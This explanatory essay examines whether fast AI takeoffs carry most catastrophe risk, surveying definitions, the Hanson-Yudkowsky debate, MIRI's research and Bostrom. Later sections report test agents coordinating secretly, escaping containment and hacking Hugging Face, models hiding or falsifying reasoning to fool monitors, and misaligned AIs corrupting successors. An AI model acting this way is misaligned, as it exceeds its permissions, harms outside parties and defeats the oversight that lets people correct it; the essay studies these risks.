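# The case that fast AI takeoffs carry most of the catastrophe risk and deserve priority

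## What does it mean to say that fast takeoffs carry most of the risk?

In writing on AI risk, a takeoff is the transition from AI that roughly matches human ability to AI that far exceeds it. Guesses at how long it would take range from days to decades. Some writers hold that most of the danger lies in fast takeoffs, which take months or less, and that people who work on AI safety should prepare for those first, even though their work would probably fail in those cases. This position combines a forecast about technology with a judgement about where safety work does the most good, and people have used "fast" to mean different things.

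### The basic terms

A takeoff begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as able as a skilled human across nearly all intellectual work. It ends with superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work. Some definitions set a higher endpoint, so the same course of events counts as a longer takeoff. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets it at a system more capable than large organisations of people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, one of several listed in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, sets it higher still, at an intelligence vastly greater than all of humanity's combined.

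In a 2014 essay, Cotton-Barratt and Ord called a takeoff fast if it would last months, weeks or days, and slow if it would last years or decades. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. A six-month takeoff is therefore fast under the first definition and moderate under the second. The first suits the argument better, because the worry is that people will not have time to react, and six months is not much time for a legislature or a field of research. The boundary is soft, though, and it matters little whether a takeoff lasts ten months or fourteen.

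The usual reason to expect a short takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of it. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965 and coined the term "intelligence explosion" for the great acceleration of AI progress that this loop would cause. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe the loop in two steps, in which better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which then builds still better systems. They expect the loop to run fastest in software, because a developer can put an improved system to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

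Recursive self-improvement can run through many AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers together, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes. It need not be a lone program rewriting its own code. The process is recursive because the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. Heavy use of AI in research does not by itself show that this is happening. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote only a few percent of the code Anthropic approved in January 2025 and more than four fifths of it by May 2026, yet they judge that the productivity gains have not reached the level that would set off an explosion. A working loop also need not lead to an explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies the term "recursive self-improvement" even to loops whose gains soon fizzle out.

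The argument is mainly concerned with catastrophe caused by misalignment, which is when an AI pursues aims its developers did not intend. Chan and colleagues worry that misaligned systems could corrupt the successors they help to build, or escape the environments meant to contain them. In a recent escape they cite, OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 internal agents to complete cybersecurity evaluations in isolation from one another, but the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Losing control of far more capable systems could, at the extreme, lead to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity, which is the scale of harm the argument means by "catastrophe".

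### Speed, surprise and locality

Much of the older debate used "fast takeoff" to describe more than how long a takeoff lasts. *Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, became the standard statement of the slow view. It opens with the contrast as futurists then drew it. A fast takeoff involved a breakthrough within a small group, while a slow one was a continuous acceleration across the economy or a large firm. This contrast combines three properties that don't have to occur together.

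Speed is how long the takeoff lasts, and locality is whether one project outgrows the rest of the world. Surprise is whether a discontinuity, a jump in ability well above what the earlier trend predicted, keeps people from seeing the takeoff coming. The researcher Katja Grace measures the size of such a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. This measure depends on which trend one extends. For example, someone who extended the trend in technological progress from the 1700s would have badly underestimated progress in the 1800s.

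The best-known early debate about takeoff was largely about locality. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI catastrophe, expected a single AI to race past the world's ability to control it, a scenario nicknamed "foom". The economist Robin Hanson disagreed, and readers often classify his view as "slow", even though he thought machine intelligence might make the world economy double in a matter of months. His objection, which *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* quotes, was that the issue is how fast one AI system grows relative to everything else. Surprise and locality are easy to conflate, and the same comparison includes both in its definition of a discontinuity, which is one project suddenly having much more advanced AI than everyone else combined.

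*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map disagreements about AI risk, distinguishes how fast AI progress is from whether it is discontinuous and whether one project pulls ahead. A feedback loop can speed up progress without causing a sudden jump, and progress can accelerate evenly enough that no project gains a lead. Still, these properties tend to occur together. If there is a discontinuity, one project will presumably reach it first and lead for a while, and fast growth makes it harder for laggards to catch up. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely.

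A takeoff can be fast without being discontinuous or local. In a hypothetical case, five companies in three countries reach AGI within a few weeks of one another. For three years beforehand, public measurements have shown AI doing more and more of the research at each company, and forecasters who extended the curve have correctly predicted the quarter. Seven months later, all five companies have superintelligence. This takeoff is continuous because progress follows the forecasters' curve every month. It is not local because staff move between the companies, methods leak, and each company sells its systems to everyone else. As a result, no company is ever more than a month ahead, and governments, factories and rival labs become more capable along with them.

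The other combinations are possible too. A lab might reach AGI a decade ahead of the trend and then need twenty years to get from there to superintelligence, which would be surprising and slow. Or one government-backed project might grow for eight years, in plain view, until it outweighed everyone else. The distinction matters because the reasons for worrying about fast takeoffs depend on different properties. If someone says that a fast takeoff is dangerous because nobody would see it coming, the danger comes from surprise, and the argument doesn't apply to the five companies. It does apply to them if the danger is that people will have only seven months to study and correct what they have built.

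### Christiano's output measure

Christiano's test uses world output, the total value of what the world economy produces in a year, rather than AGI or superintelligence. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* notes a third possibility, "no takeoff", for people who think output will never double within a year.

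*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says that world output now doubles about every 25 years, or grows a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. So the "slow" path includes a period when the economy grows more than six times as fast as it does today, followed by far faster growth. Christiano made this point in the 2018 essay, where he wrote that the disagreement is mainly about what happens before superintelligence, and that a slow takeoff in his sense means AI has a larger effect on the world, sooner.

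In reply to the post *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano gave a calculation that shows how abrupt a "slow" takeoff could look. He supposed that AI can replace human labour perfectly, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. The figures below hold human output at 100.

| Year | Human output | AI output | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
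| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 1 | 100 | 4 | 104 |
| 2 | 100 | 11 | 111 |
| 3 | 100 | 33 | 133 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 5 | 100 | 300 | 400 |

The first one-year doubling comes in the fifth year, when the total goes from 200 to 400. Over the four years before that, the total goes from 101 to 200, which is just short of a doubling, but ordinary growth in the human part makes up the difference. The takeoff therefore counts as slow, but only barely. AI grows from about 1% of the economy to three quarters of it in five years. On this simple model, whether the takeoff is fast or slow depends on whether AI output grows by more or less than a factor of three each year. If people and AI produce more together than they would separately, AI affects output earlier and the takeoff is slower.

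Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, complained in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* that "slow" really meant "smooth", and that a smooth takeoff might well arrive earlier than a fast one because AI would be contributing to AI development all along.

The output test and the duration test can disagree. Suppose that AI short of AGI spreads through the economy and doubles output in four years, and that AGI then arrives and becomes superintelligent within five months. That takeoff is slow by Christiano's output test but fast by duration. The reverse can happen if AI improves for three years past AGI inside a few laboratories while regulators and slow customers keep it out of the wider economy. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* distinguishes a "capabilities takeoff", in what AI can do, from an "impact takeoff",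 in what it does to the world. Yudkowsky stressed the difference in a 2021 exchange with Christiano, saying he expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until a superintelligence killed everyone, so output would give no warning. The argument about risk is best read in terms of capabilities and duration, and evidence about output supports it only indirectly.

### The argument in five premises

Few authors state the whole case. Reconstructed, it runs:

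1. A fast takeoff is likely enough to matter.
2. Catastrophe is much more likely in a fast takeoff than in a slow one.
3. So most of the risk of catastrophe lies in fast takeoffs.
4. Work aimed at fast takeoffs has enough effect there to repay it.
5. So work aimed at fast takeoffs should come first.

Premise 3 depends on the probabilities behind the first two. If a slow takeoff is four times as likely as a fast one, catastrophe must be more than four times as likely in a fast takeoff as in a slow one for fast takeoffs to carry over half of the risk.

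Premise 5 is about what people should do, and the two kinds of takeoff call for different work. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a sudden takeoff would require researchers to have the theory of how to align an AI finished in advance, with no trial and error. The slower the takeoff one expects, the more it makes sense to build up the ability to steer governments and companies as events unfold. Someone with a year to spend has to choose between these, and the size of a risk is not enough to decide. The choice depends on the marginal value of the work, meaning the good done by one more unit of it, given everything other people will do anyway.

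Write *R*<sub>F</sub> for the probability that takeoff is fast and ends in catastrophe, and *R*<sub>S</sub> for the probability that it is slow and ends in catastrophe. Write *t*<sub>F</sub> and *t*<sub>S</sub> for the fraction of each risk that one more unit of work would remove. These fractions measure tractability. Leaving aside work that helps in both cases, the next unit should go to fast takeoffs when

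*R*<sub>F</sub> × *t*<sub>F</sub> > *R*<sub>S</sub> × *t*<sub>S</sub>.

Premise 3 is only the claim that *R*<sub>F</sub> is larger than *R*<sub>S</sub>. Suppose, for illustration, that *R*<sub>F</sub> is 16% and *R*<sub>S</sub> is 4%, so that fast takeoffs carry four fifths of the risk. Suppose also that a year of a team's work would remove either a thousandth of the risk from fast takeoffs or a hundredth of the risk from slow ones. A year on fast takeoffs would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.016 percentage points, while a year on slow takeoffs would lower it by 0.04 points, two and a half times as much. Premise 3 would then be true, but the conclusion that fast takeoffs deserve priority would be false. To rule out such cases, premise 4 must state that even if work on fast takeoffs is less effective than work on slow ones, the difference is not large enough to cancel the difference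 in risk.

The conclusion can also hold without premise 3. Suppose *R*<sub>F</sub> is 5% and *R*<sub>S</sub> is 15%, so that slow takeoffs carry three quarters of the risk. If a year's work would remove 0.5% of the fast risk but only 0.1% of the slow risk, it would reduce the fast risk by 0.025 percentage points and the slow risk by 0.015, so fast takeoffs would still deserve priority.

A difference like that could come from neglectedness, which is how little other work people will do on a problem. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, for example, expected a slow takeoff to alarm society and bring in perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before it began. A fast takeoff would leave no time for that, so each piece of early work would make up a larger share of the total. They concluded that safety research should generally focus on fast takeoffs as a hedge, and this conclusion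 did not depend on fast takeoffs carrying most of the risk. They confined the advice to technical research, and wrote that people choosing a broader strategy should not take a fast takeoff for granted, because their choices may change how likely one is.

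## Who has argued for putting fast takeoffs first?

### From Good to the foom debate

Good's 1965 paper supplied the mechanism for the argument but little else. He thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine far surpassed the cleverest people at every intellectual activity, since designing machines is one of those activities. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, and this proviso is the closest the passage comes to a warning. Good didn't say how long the explosion would take or discuss how to divide up safety work. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early.

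The case for safety work took shape at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked. In late 2008 he and Hanson debated the intelligence explosion for a month on their shared blog, and MIRI later collected the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Near the end, Yudkowsky listed his positions without defending them. He expected an AI to reach a point where it could keep improving itself, and then to become vastly more capable. By default, its builders would understand it only shallowly. It would change itself haphazardly, and its values might drift until it learned to improve itself without altering them, after which they would stay fixed permanently. He thought a single misstep could be fatal and that testing alone could not guarantee the AI had the right values. The list covers half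 of premise 2, that a fast takeoff would probably end badly, but includes no estimate for a slow one.

Yudkowsky asserted premise 1, that a fast takeoff is likely enough to matter, in a much stronger form than the argument needs. His post *Hard Takeoff* (2008), from the debate, compares self-improvement to investing. A fixed holding of bonds pays out at a constant rate, but if the investor buys more bonds with the returns, the holding grows exponentially. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that improves its own ability to make improvements should likewise either run out of them quickly or race ahead, and that only a finely tuned law of diminishing returns would keep it at a pace people could follow. One reader objected that exponential growth can happen at any rate, and that Yudkowsky had not estimated the rate. Yudkowsky's colleague Anna Salamon was almost as confident, writing that the range of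 scenarios without a fairly rapid takeoff "appears comparatively small, although non-negligible" (Salamon 2011).

Hanson attacked premise 1. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. Engelbart's team showed the public the first mouse in 1968, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson argued that if any small group could have improved its own tools until it outran everyone else, it should have been this one, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones. Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzee and human brains have almost the same parts, yet only humans do science. Both examples are about locality and have little to do with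 how long a takeoff would last.

Hanson took Yudkowsky to be predicting that an AI would go from unimportant to able to take over the world in about a week, but Yudkowsky replied that a foom lasting two years would "still carry the weight of the argument". Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky said that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of. His scenario therefore relied on secrecy and a local lead at least as much as on speed, and his argument also applies to two-year takeoffs, which are slow by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition.

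In a live debate in 2011, Hanson conceded that there was some chance Yudkowsky was right, that somebody ought to work on the problem, and that Yudkowsky looked like a good candidate. He disputed only the probability. He thus accepted a weaker version of the conclusion, that the danger deserves a few people's full attention even if it isn't the main danger.

Some readers were already disputing Premise 5, that work on fast takeoffs should come first, in the comments under the 2008 post *Hard Takeoff*. One wrote that it is rational to plan for the most dangerous situations that are still survivable. Another warned against a strategy with a 1% chance of saving people in a situation that is 90% likely, if the same strategy would doom them in the other 10% of cases, which they would otherwise have survived. Such a strategy would add 0.9 percentage points to the chance of survival and subtract 10.

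### MIRI's research agenda

The fullest account of the technical view behind MIRI's work is a 93-page report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013). It uses the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, to introduce feedback. A reactor sustains itself when each neutron leads, on average, to more than one new neutron. In Chicago the average was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It would have doubled every tenth of a second if about 0.6% of the neutrons were not released late. The physicist Enrico Fermi had calculated beforehand at which layer of uranium the pile would become self-sustaining, so he could approach that point in small steps and shut the reaction down after 28 minutes. Someone who kept adding bricks without knowing what would happen could have killed many people at the university.

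Yudkowsky meant the reactor as an illustration and said it was not evidence about how AI would behave. He concluded from it that nobody understands machine intelligence as well as Fermi understood uranium. In his report he therefore asks how much further improvement an AI gets from each improvement it makes to itself. MIRI's *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released* (2013) describes this as one of the open problems in its research programme, so the institute most committed to premise 1 was still researching the growth curve.

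Yudkowsky summarised the case for doing safety research at all in four claims. First, an AI could improve itself quickly by human standards, so plans that rely on people reacting to AIs, restraining them or punishing them would probably fail in the long run. Second, a very capable mind can have almost any goal. Third, human values are too complicated to capture in a simple instruction. Fourth, AIs with most goals would want resources, so they could harm people without wishing to. If all four are true, a great deal depends on whether the first AI to go through an intelligence explosion has the right goals and keeps them. MIRI worked on both problems.

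Preserving an AI's goals is hard because the AI might rewrite itself many times. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky wanted a guarantee that would hold through a billion successive modifications. If each modification had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's goals, a billion would produce about a thousand corruptions. For a 99% chance of no corruption, the risk per modification would have to be about one in a hundred billion. Testing can't establish a risk that small, so MIRI's researchers turned to mathematical proof.

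There they ran into a problem in logic. Suppose an AI is deciding whether to replace itself with a successor that will act only when it has proved that an action is safe. To approve the successor, the AI has to conclude that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. If both reason from the same axioms, the AI must accept "if I can prove this, it is true" for every statement. Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows that a formal system of the usual kind can prove that sentence only for statements it can already prove. The AI could approve a successor that reasons from weaker axioms, but then every generation would be weaker than the last. MIRI's researchers spent years looking for ways around this problem. They could do the work on paper, without an advanced AI to experiment on, which suited people who expected to have no time for experiments.

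The other problem was giving an AI the right goals in the first place. Yudkowsky thought nearly right goals would not help, just as dialling nine tenths of his phone number correctly would not connect a caller to someone 90% similar to him. He proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want after full reflection and act on whatever those wishes had most coherently in common, rather than on its programmers' own ideals.

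The belief that people would not be able to learn by trial and error appears in several of these texts. The 2008 remark that one misstep could be fatal is one example. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that "we probably only get one chance" to build something smarter than people that cares about what they value. In MIRI's formal technical agenda, written in 2014, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein argued that even extensive testing would be insufficient at these stakes, and that researchers should first understand in theory why a system would behave well. MIRI has since wound that programme down, but the idea of a single chance is also central to the book that Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2025. The idea doesn't strictly require a fast takeoff. If an AI took ten years to become able to overpower everyone, people would still get only one chance at the end, although they would have had ten years of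 weaker systems to learn from.

The 2013 report comes closest to supporting premise 4, that work aimed at fast takeoffs has enough effect to be worth doing, in a remark about variance. Yudkowsky wrote that the more an AI gains from improving itself, the more the outcome depends on what people choose to do beforehand. He did not consider a fast takeoff bad in itself, and thought it could go very well if the AI had the right goals. He said he would keep trying to build a friendly AI that went through a local explosion even if events did not naturally tend that way. So MIRI's work on fast takeoffs was partly preparation for one it hoped to bring about, not only protection against one that somebody else might cause.

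### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought these ideas to a much wider audience. He treated the speed of a takeoff as the effort going into improving the AI divided by the difficulty of improving it further. While people do the research, the effort grows slowly. Once the AI does most of it, the effort grows with the AI's own ability, so progress becomes exponential even if the difficulty stays constant, and faster than exponential if the difficulty falls. Bostrom concluded that a slow takeoff was less likely than a fast or moderate one, though his moderate category stretches from months to years.

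Bostrom also came closer than Yudkowsky to saying why speed changes what people should do. A slow takeoff would give them time to try different approaches in turn and train new experts, but in a fast one hardly anyone would have time to deliberate, and humanity's fate would depend mostly on preparations already in place. He advised working on problems that need solutions before an intelligence explosion. This supports premise 1 and gives a reason for premise 2. It also makes a case for early work, but Bostrom did not calculate what share of the total risk lies in fast takeoffs, and his advice to finish certain work in time applies at any speed.

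### Hanson's argument from the other side

Hanson, who thought fast takeoffs unlikely, gave the clearest statement that concern about AI depends on them. In a 2017 essay on his blog, he wrote that he had looked for other reasons why society should make AI risk a priority now, but foom still seemed to him to be the main one. He complained that almost nobody was examining how likely foom was, and that even Bostrom's book basically just assumed it. The complaint is harsh, since the book has a chapter about takeoff speed, but it is fairer when applied to locality, which was what Hanson cared about.

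Hanson's argument begins with ordinary organisations. Firms, cities and nations are more powerful than almost any individual and, in his view, smarter too. Founders who lose control of their organisations may also lose their investment and face lawsuits or retaliation, so they have good reason to manage them carefully, and everyone else can mostly leave them to it. Outsiders do not need to approve a firm's every decision or understand its motives. If it does harm, they can sue it or its owners, stop dealing with it, punish it for breaking social norms, or join political coalitions against it. These methods sometimes fail, as wars and thefts show, but no organisation has yet destroyed the world.

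Hanson saw no reason why the same methods would fail for AI. He thought the people who build an AI system should worry about losing control of it, just as the founders of a firm should worry about losing control of the firm. He thought the rest of society could wait to worry until it knew what such systems looked like, especially if they were decades or centuries away.

A local explosion would break this arrangement. In Hanson's description, a small team finds a major improvement to its AI's design, and the improved system helps the team find several more. Within hours to months, the system is better than the rest of the world combined, including all other AIs, at inventing things or at stealing and keeping resources. Law and competition could not restrain it, so safety would depend on how its makers had designed it at the start. Hanson stressed that this is a lot to believe. A team that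 starts out tiny on a global scale has to outgrow everyone else, which does not follow from machines becoming far smarter than people, even soon, or from the whole economy speeding up.

Hanson allowed one other reason for society's concern, the wish to keep the present generation in control of all later ones. Every generation so far has lost control to its successors, and he thought the problem very hard and not obviously worth solving. That motive aside, a low estimate of the chance of foom makes AI risk work today much less valuable. Hanson in effect accepted premise 3, that most of the risk lies in fast takeoffs, at least for risks that outsiders should act on now. He rejected the conclusion because he rejected premise 1.

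The argument is weakest when a takeoff is fast but not local. Lawsuits and elections take months or years, so they might fail in a seven-month takeoff even if no company pulled ahead. Rival AIs might restrain one another, but Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that people could still lose out in a widely shared explosion, because new ways of thinking that spread easily between machines do not transfer to human brains.

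In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson explained why belief in foom, a sudden intelligence explosion, makes early work reasonable. If nobody can influence the explosion afterwards, people have to act before it, and because nobody knows when it will come, they have to act now. If advanced AI is two centuries away on average but could arrive all at once in any year, the chance that it arrives next year is half a percent, which Hanson thought high enough to justify doing something. If progress comes in many small steps instead, advanced AI will take close to two centuries, and people can wait.

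Hanson also said that many people had moved away from the foom scenario without offering other reasons to start early. He thought building a field of AI safety so far ahead was like asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war. That comparison depended heavily on his belief that human-level AI was at least a century away. It is much weaker now that AI writes most of Anthropic's code, but his point about law and competition does not depend on when human-level AI arrives.

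### Wei Dai's reply

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI safety, answered the 2017 essay in a discussion on LessWrong. He argued that if people will have to work on the problem eventually, when to start depends on how hard it is and on which warning sign would still leave enough time. Someone who does not believe in foom can therefore still think the work is urgent, if they think the relevant signs have already appeared. Dai's example was Christiano, who did not think foom very likely but considered alignment research urgent. At the time, Christiano gave about a 15% chance that AI would make human labour obsolete within ten years, and 35% within twenty.

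Hanson replied that he had used "the main reason" to mean the best argument, not what actually motivates people. He called Christiano's figures "crazy extreme" and offered to bet against them. He said that a few people should keep watch, but that others were calling for much more.

Dai had a further reason for starting early, even if AGI were a century away. The safest approaches to alignment seemed to him to require answers to hard philosophical problems, which might take the whole century. In that case, a clear ten-year warning would come far too late. He also doubted that people could save up effort for later as they can save money, since keeping a researcher out of the field today does not add one in the future. Hanson was sceptical that the philosophy would be much use, and expected better work once people could study actual systems. Dai's reply rebuts the claim that only foom can justify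 early work, but it leaves open whether fast takeoffs deserve more of that work than slow ones, because his reasons apply to both.

### The missing statement

No known text by a MIRI author states the whole argument. Yudkowsky and Salamon asserted premise 1, and Yudkowsky argued at length that an intelligence explosion would by default go badly. Neither worked out how the risk divides between fast and slow takeoffs, or compared a year's work on one with a year's work on the other.

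People who expect fast takeoffs may not have needed to argue for putting them first. Someone who gives slow takeoffs a one-in-ten chance, and thinks catastrophe equally likely either way, already believes that fast ones carry nine tenths of the risk. Premise 3 then follows without premise 2, and such a person is little tempted to work on anything else. The harder form of the argument, that fast takeoffs deserve priority even if they are unlikely and work on them will probably fail, matters mostly to people who take slow takeoffs seriously, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord did. MIRI was also slow to publish on the subject. When someone on LessWrong asked whether anyone had rebutted Christiano's 2018 essay, a MIRI staff member replied that the institute had not had time to write a thorough response and was trying to keep its researchers free for other work.

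A comment in the discussion of Hanson's essay comes closer to the full argument than anything MIRI published. The commenter supposed that there was a 50% chance of foom, and that without foom, evidence of danger would eventually bring in ten times as much funding. The commenter concluded that people who already cared should spend their money on the foom case, because more reluctant funders would pay for work on the other one. The comment covers premises 1, 4 and 5 in two sentences but makes no claim about which kind of takeoff is more dangerous.

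## Why would a fast takeoff be more dangerous?

Premise 2 is the claim that catastrophe is much more likely in a fast takeoff than in a slow one. Speed does no harm by itself, because if AI, safety research and lawmaking all ran ten times as fast, people would presumably reach the same outcome in a tenth of the time. So anyone defending premise 2 has to identify a protection that doesn't speed up along with AI. Toby Ord gives four reasons for concern in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, and Chan and colleagues give several of the same ones.

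### Finding and fixing faults

Engineers have made most technologies safe by building them, seeing how they fail and repairing them. For an AI, this means noticing misbehavior, working out how training caused it, changing the training and testing the next model. A fast takeoff leaves time for fewer rounds of this process. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that if each new model is a bigger jump from the last, society loses the chance to learn from the harm done by AIs of intermediate power.

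An example with invented numbers shows how much the speed of a takeoff could matter. Suppose a superintelligence built with today's safety methods would have a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each six-month cycle of finding and fixing faults halves that chance. A three-month takeoff ends before the first cycle does, so the risk stays at 60%. A five-year takeoff allows ten cycles, which cut the risk to about 0.06%. The fast takeoff is then about 1,000 times as dangerous, so fast takeoffs would account for most of the risk even if slow ones were several hundred times as likely.

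This result assumes that every fault shows up early enough for someone to fix it. Suppose half of the risk comes from faults that stay hidden until the AI is powerful. Ten cycles remove nearly all of the visible half and none of the hidden half, so a slow takeoff still carries a risk of about 30%, and a fast one is only twice as dangerous. Even a small hidden share would greatly reduce the ratio between the two risks.

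| Share of the risk from hidden faults | Risk in a three-month takeoff | Risk in a five-year takeoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.06% | about 1,000 |
| 1% | 60% | 0.66% | about 90 |
| 10% | 60% | 6.1% | about 10 |
| 50% | 60% | 30% | about 2 |
| All | 60% | 60% | 1 |

On these numbers, if slow takeoffs are four times as likely as fast ones, a hidden share of one quarter is enough to make premise 3 false.

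Repairs must also still work on stronger AIs. If each cycle removes only a tenth of the remaining risk because the fixes carry over poorly, ten cycles bring 60% down to about 21%, and the fast takeoff is about three times as dangerous. For example, training a model not to cheat might stop the cheating that graders can see but leave the underlying tendency. So the argument depends on how many of the dangerous faults people can see in weaker systems and how well the repairs carry over to stronger ones.

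In the extreme case, an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to take control. People would then discover the fault only on the critical try, the first time they build an AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned. Writers on AI risk disagree about how much a slow takeoff would help in this case.

### Safety work that falls behind

The toy example keeps the repair cycle at six months however capable AI becomes, which may be too pessimistic. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI could speed up safety research as well. If AIs made repairs ten times as fast, a cycle would take about 18 days, a three-month takeoff would allow five cycles, and the risk would fall to about 2%.

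How well defences can keep up depends on how much of the work happens on computers. In cybersecurity, attack and defence are both largely digital, so Chan and colleagues think they could speed up together. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and inject it into one person at a time.

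Research on misalignment falls somewhere in between. AIs could run many of the experiments quickly, but a company's leaders would still have to decide whether the results justified stopping a training run, and a legislature would have to agree on a law. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* says AI capabilities could outrun deliberation inside the company, as well as technical safety research and society's ability to understand what is happening.

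The order in which abilities arrive also affects how much time there is to respond. Society would have more time if AI became superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it became superhuman at everything else, and less if AI could help design dangerous pathogens before developers had adequate safeguards against misuse.

### Checking and building successors

AI companies already use AIs to watch other AIs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company runs detectors on a model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine what the model did and any available reasoning. This works only if the checker understands the system it is checking. A model that people have learned to trust may understand a new model that is only slightly more capable, but it could miss a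 problem in a much more capable one or be deceived by it.

Oversight already appears to be getting harder. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or write a misleading version to satisfy monitors. Mills's sources are anonymous, but Chan and colleagues also write that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee.

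This danger comes more from the size of the jump between models than from how quickly they arrive. A developer could keep each jump small during a fast takeoff. But if a new model arrived every week, the developer would have only a week to test each one before using it to check its successor.

An AI that helps build its successor may write the training code, produce the training data and grade the answers. If it is misaligned, it could pass on its own aims or weaken the tests that would expose them, and one such system could corrupt every AI that came after it. The same could happen in a slow takeoff if AIs do the research, but people would have more time to look for the problem. If a careful audit takes two months and a new generation arrives every week, developers will have built eight more generations on the suspect one before the audit is done. If generations are a year apart, the auditors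 can finish before the next one exists.

The auditors also need to understand the work, and people may lose that expertise as they do less of it. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, in March 2026 AI did 1% of the company's research and development with people supervising only in broad terms, and by August it did 26% that way.

So far, the evidence that AIs can lead one another to misbehave comes from AIs working together. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, one agent stopped because it judged the attack unauthorised, then continued after another agent posted a go-ahead. Other agents refused to take part. The episode shows that one AI's aims can spread to others, but it provides little evidence about whether an AI would deliberately corrupt the models it builds.

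### When a small lead becomes decisive

Suppose AI capability, on some measure, doubles every year. A company three months ahead of its rivals then has systems about 1.2 times as capable as theirs. If capability doubles every month, the same three-month lead makes its systems eight times as capable. For this reason, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats rapid self-improvement as more likely to produce a single winner.

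Chan and colleagues worry mostly about how people would use such a lead. A state could turn a modest advantage in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, and rivals who saw this coming might strike first. The lead also matters if the leading AI is misaligned, because there might be no other AI or government strong enough to stop it.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, doubts that intelligence turns into power so quickly. Luuk simulated agents that make progress by testing ideas. A smarter agent chooses better ideas, but each test takes it just as long as any other agent. An agent that always chose the best available idea needed 9.4 units of time to finish in a digital setting, and 902 in a setting meant to resemble physical experiments, where each test took a hundred times as long. Mandatory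 approvals also reduced the advantage of being smarter. In the digital setting, a superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one, but only 2.8 times as fast when some steps required authorisation.

Luuk's simulation assumes that a superintelligence couldn't shorten the tests, so it can't show that this is true. It does show how much the physical world would slow a takeover if the assumption is right. Luuk accepts that the limits are weaker in purely digital domains, which offers little reassurance because AI agents have already broken into another company's computers.

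Speed can't widen a lead that nobody has, so this reason for worrying about fast takeoffs applies only to local ones.

### Do warnings lead to action?

A slow takeoff would probably produce more warning shots, visible AI failures short of catastrophe that could prompt people to act. It would also give people longer to act on each one. This makes a slow takeoff safer only if people act, and the Hugging Face incident is a test of whether they do.

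OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", but by its own account it had missed earlier ones. The agents began leaving one another messages on 12 May, and in late May an internal team noticed some of this activity, along with internet access that the tests were supposed to prevent. When the agents caused an outage in early July, the leaders who dealt with it didn't know the message board existed. Staff rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the board, and resumed the tests. Within days the agents had set up another board and broken into Hugging Face.

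OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, about seven weeks after the internal team's first sighting. OpenAI later found that its current system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but the company hadn't been running such monitors on these tests. In a three-month takeoff, a seven-week delay would use up more than half the available time. If AI were also progressing ten times as fast as it is today, it would advance in those seven weeks by more than it now does in a year.

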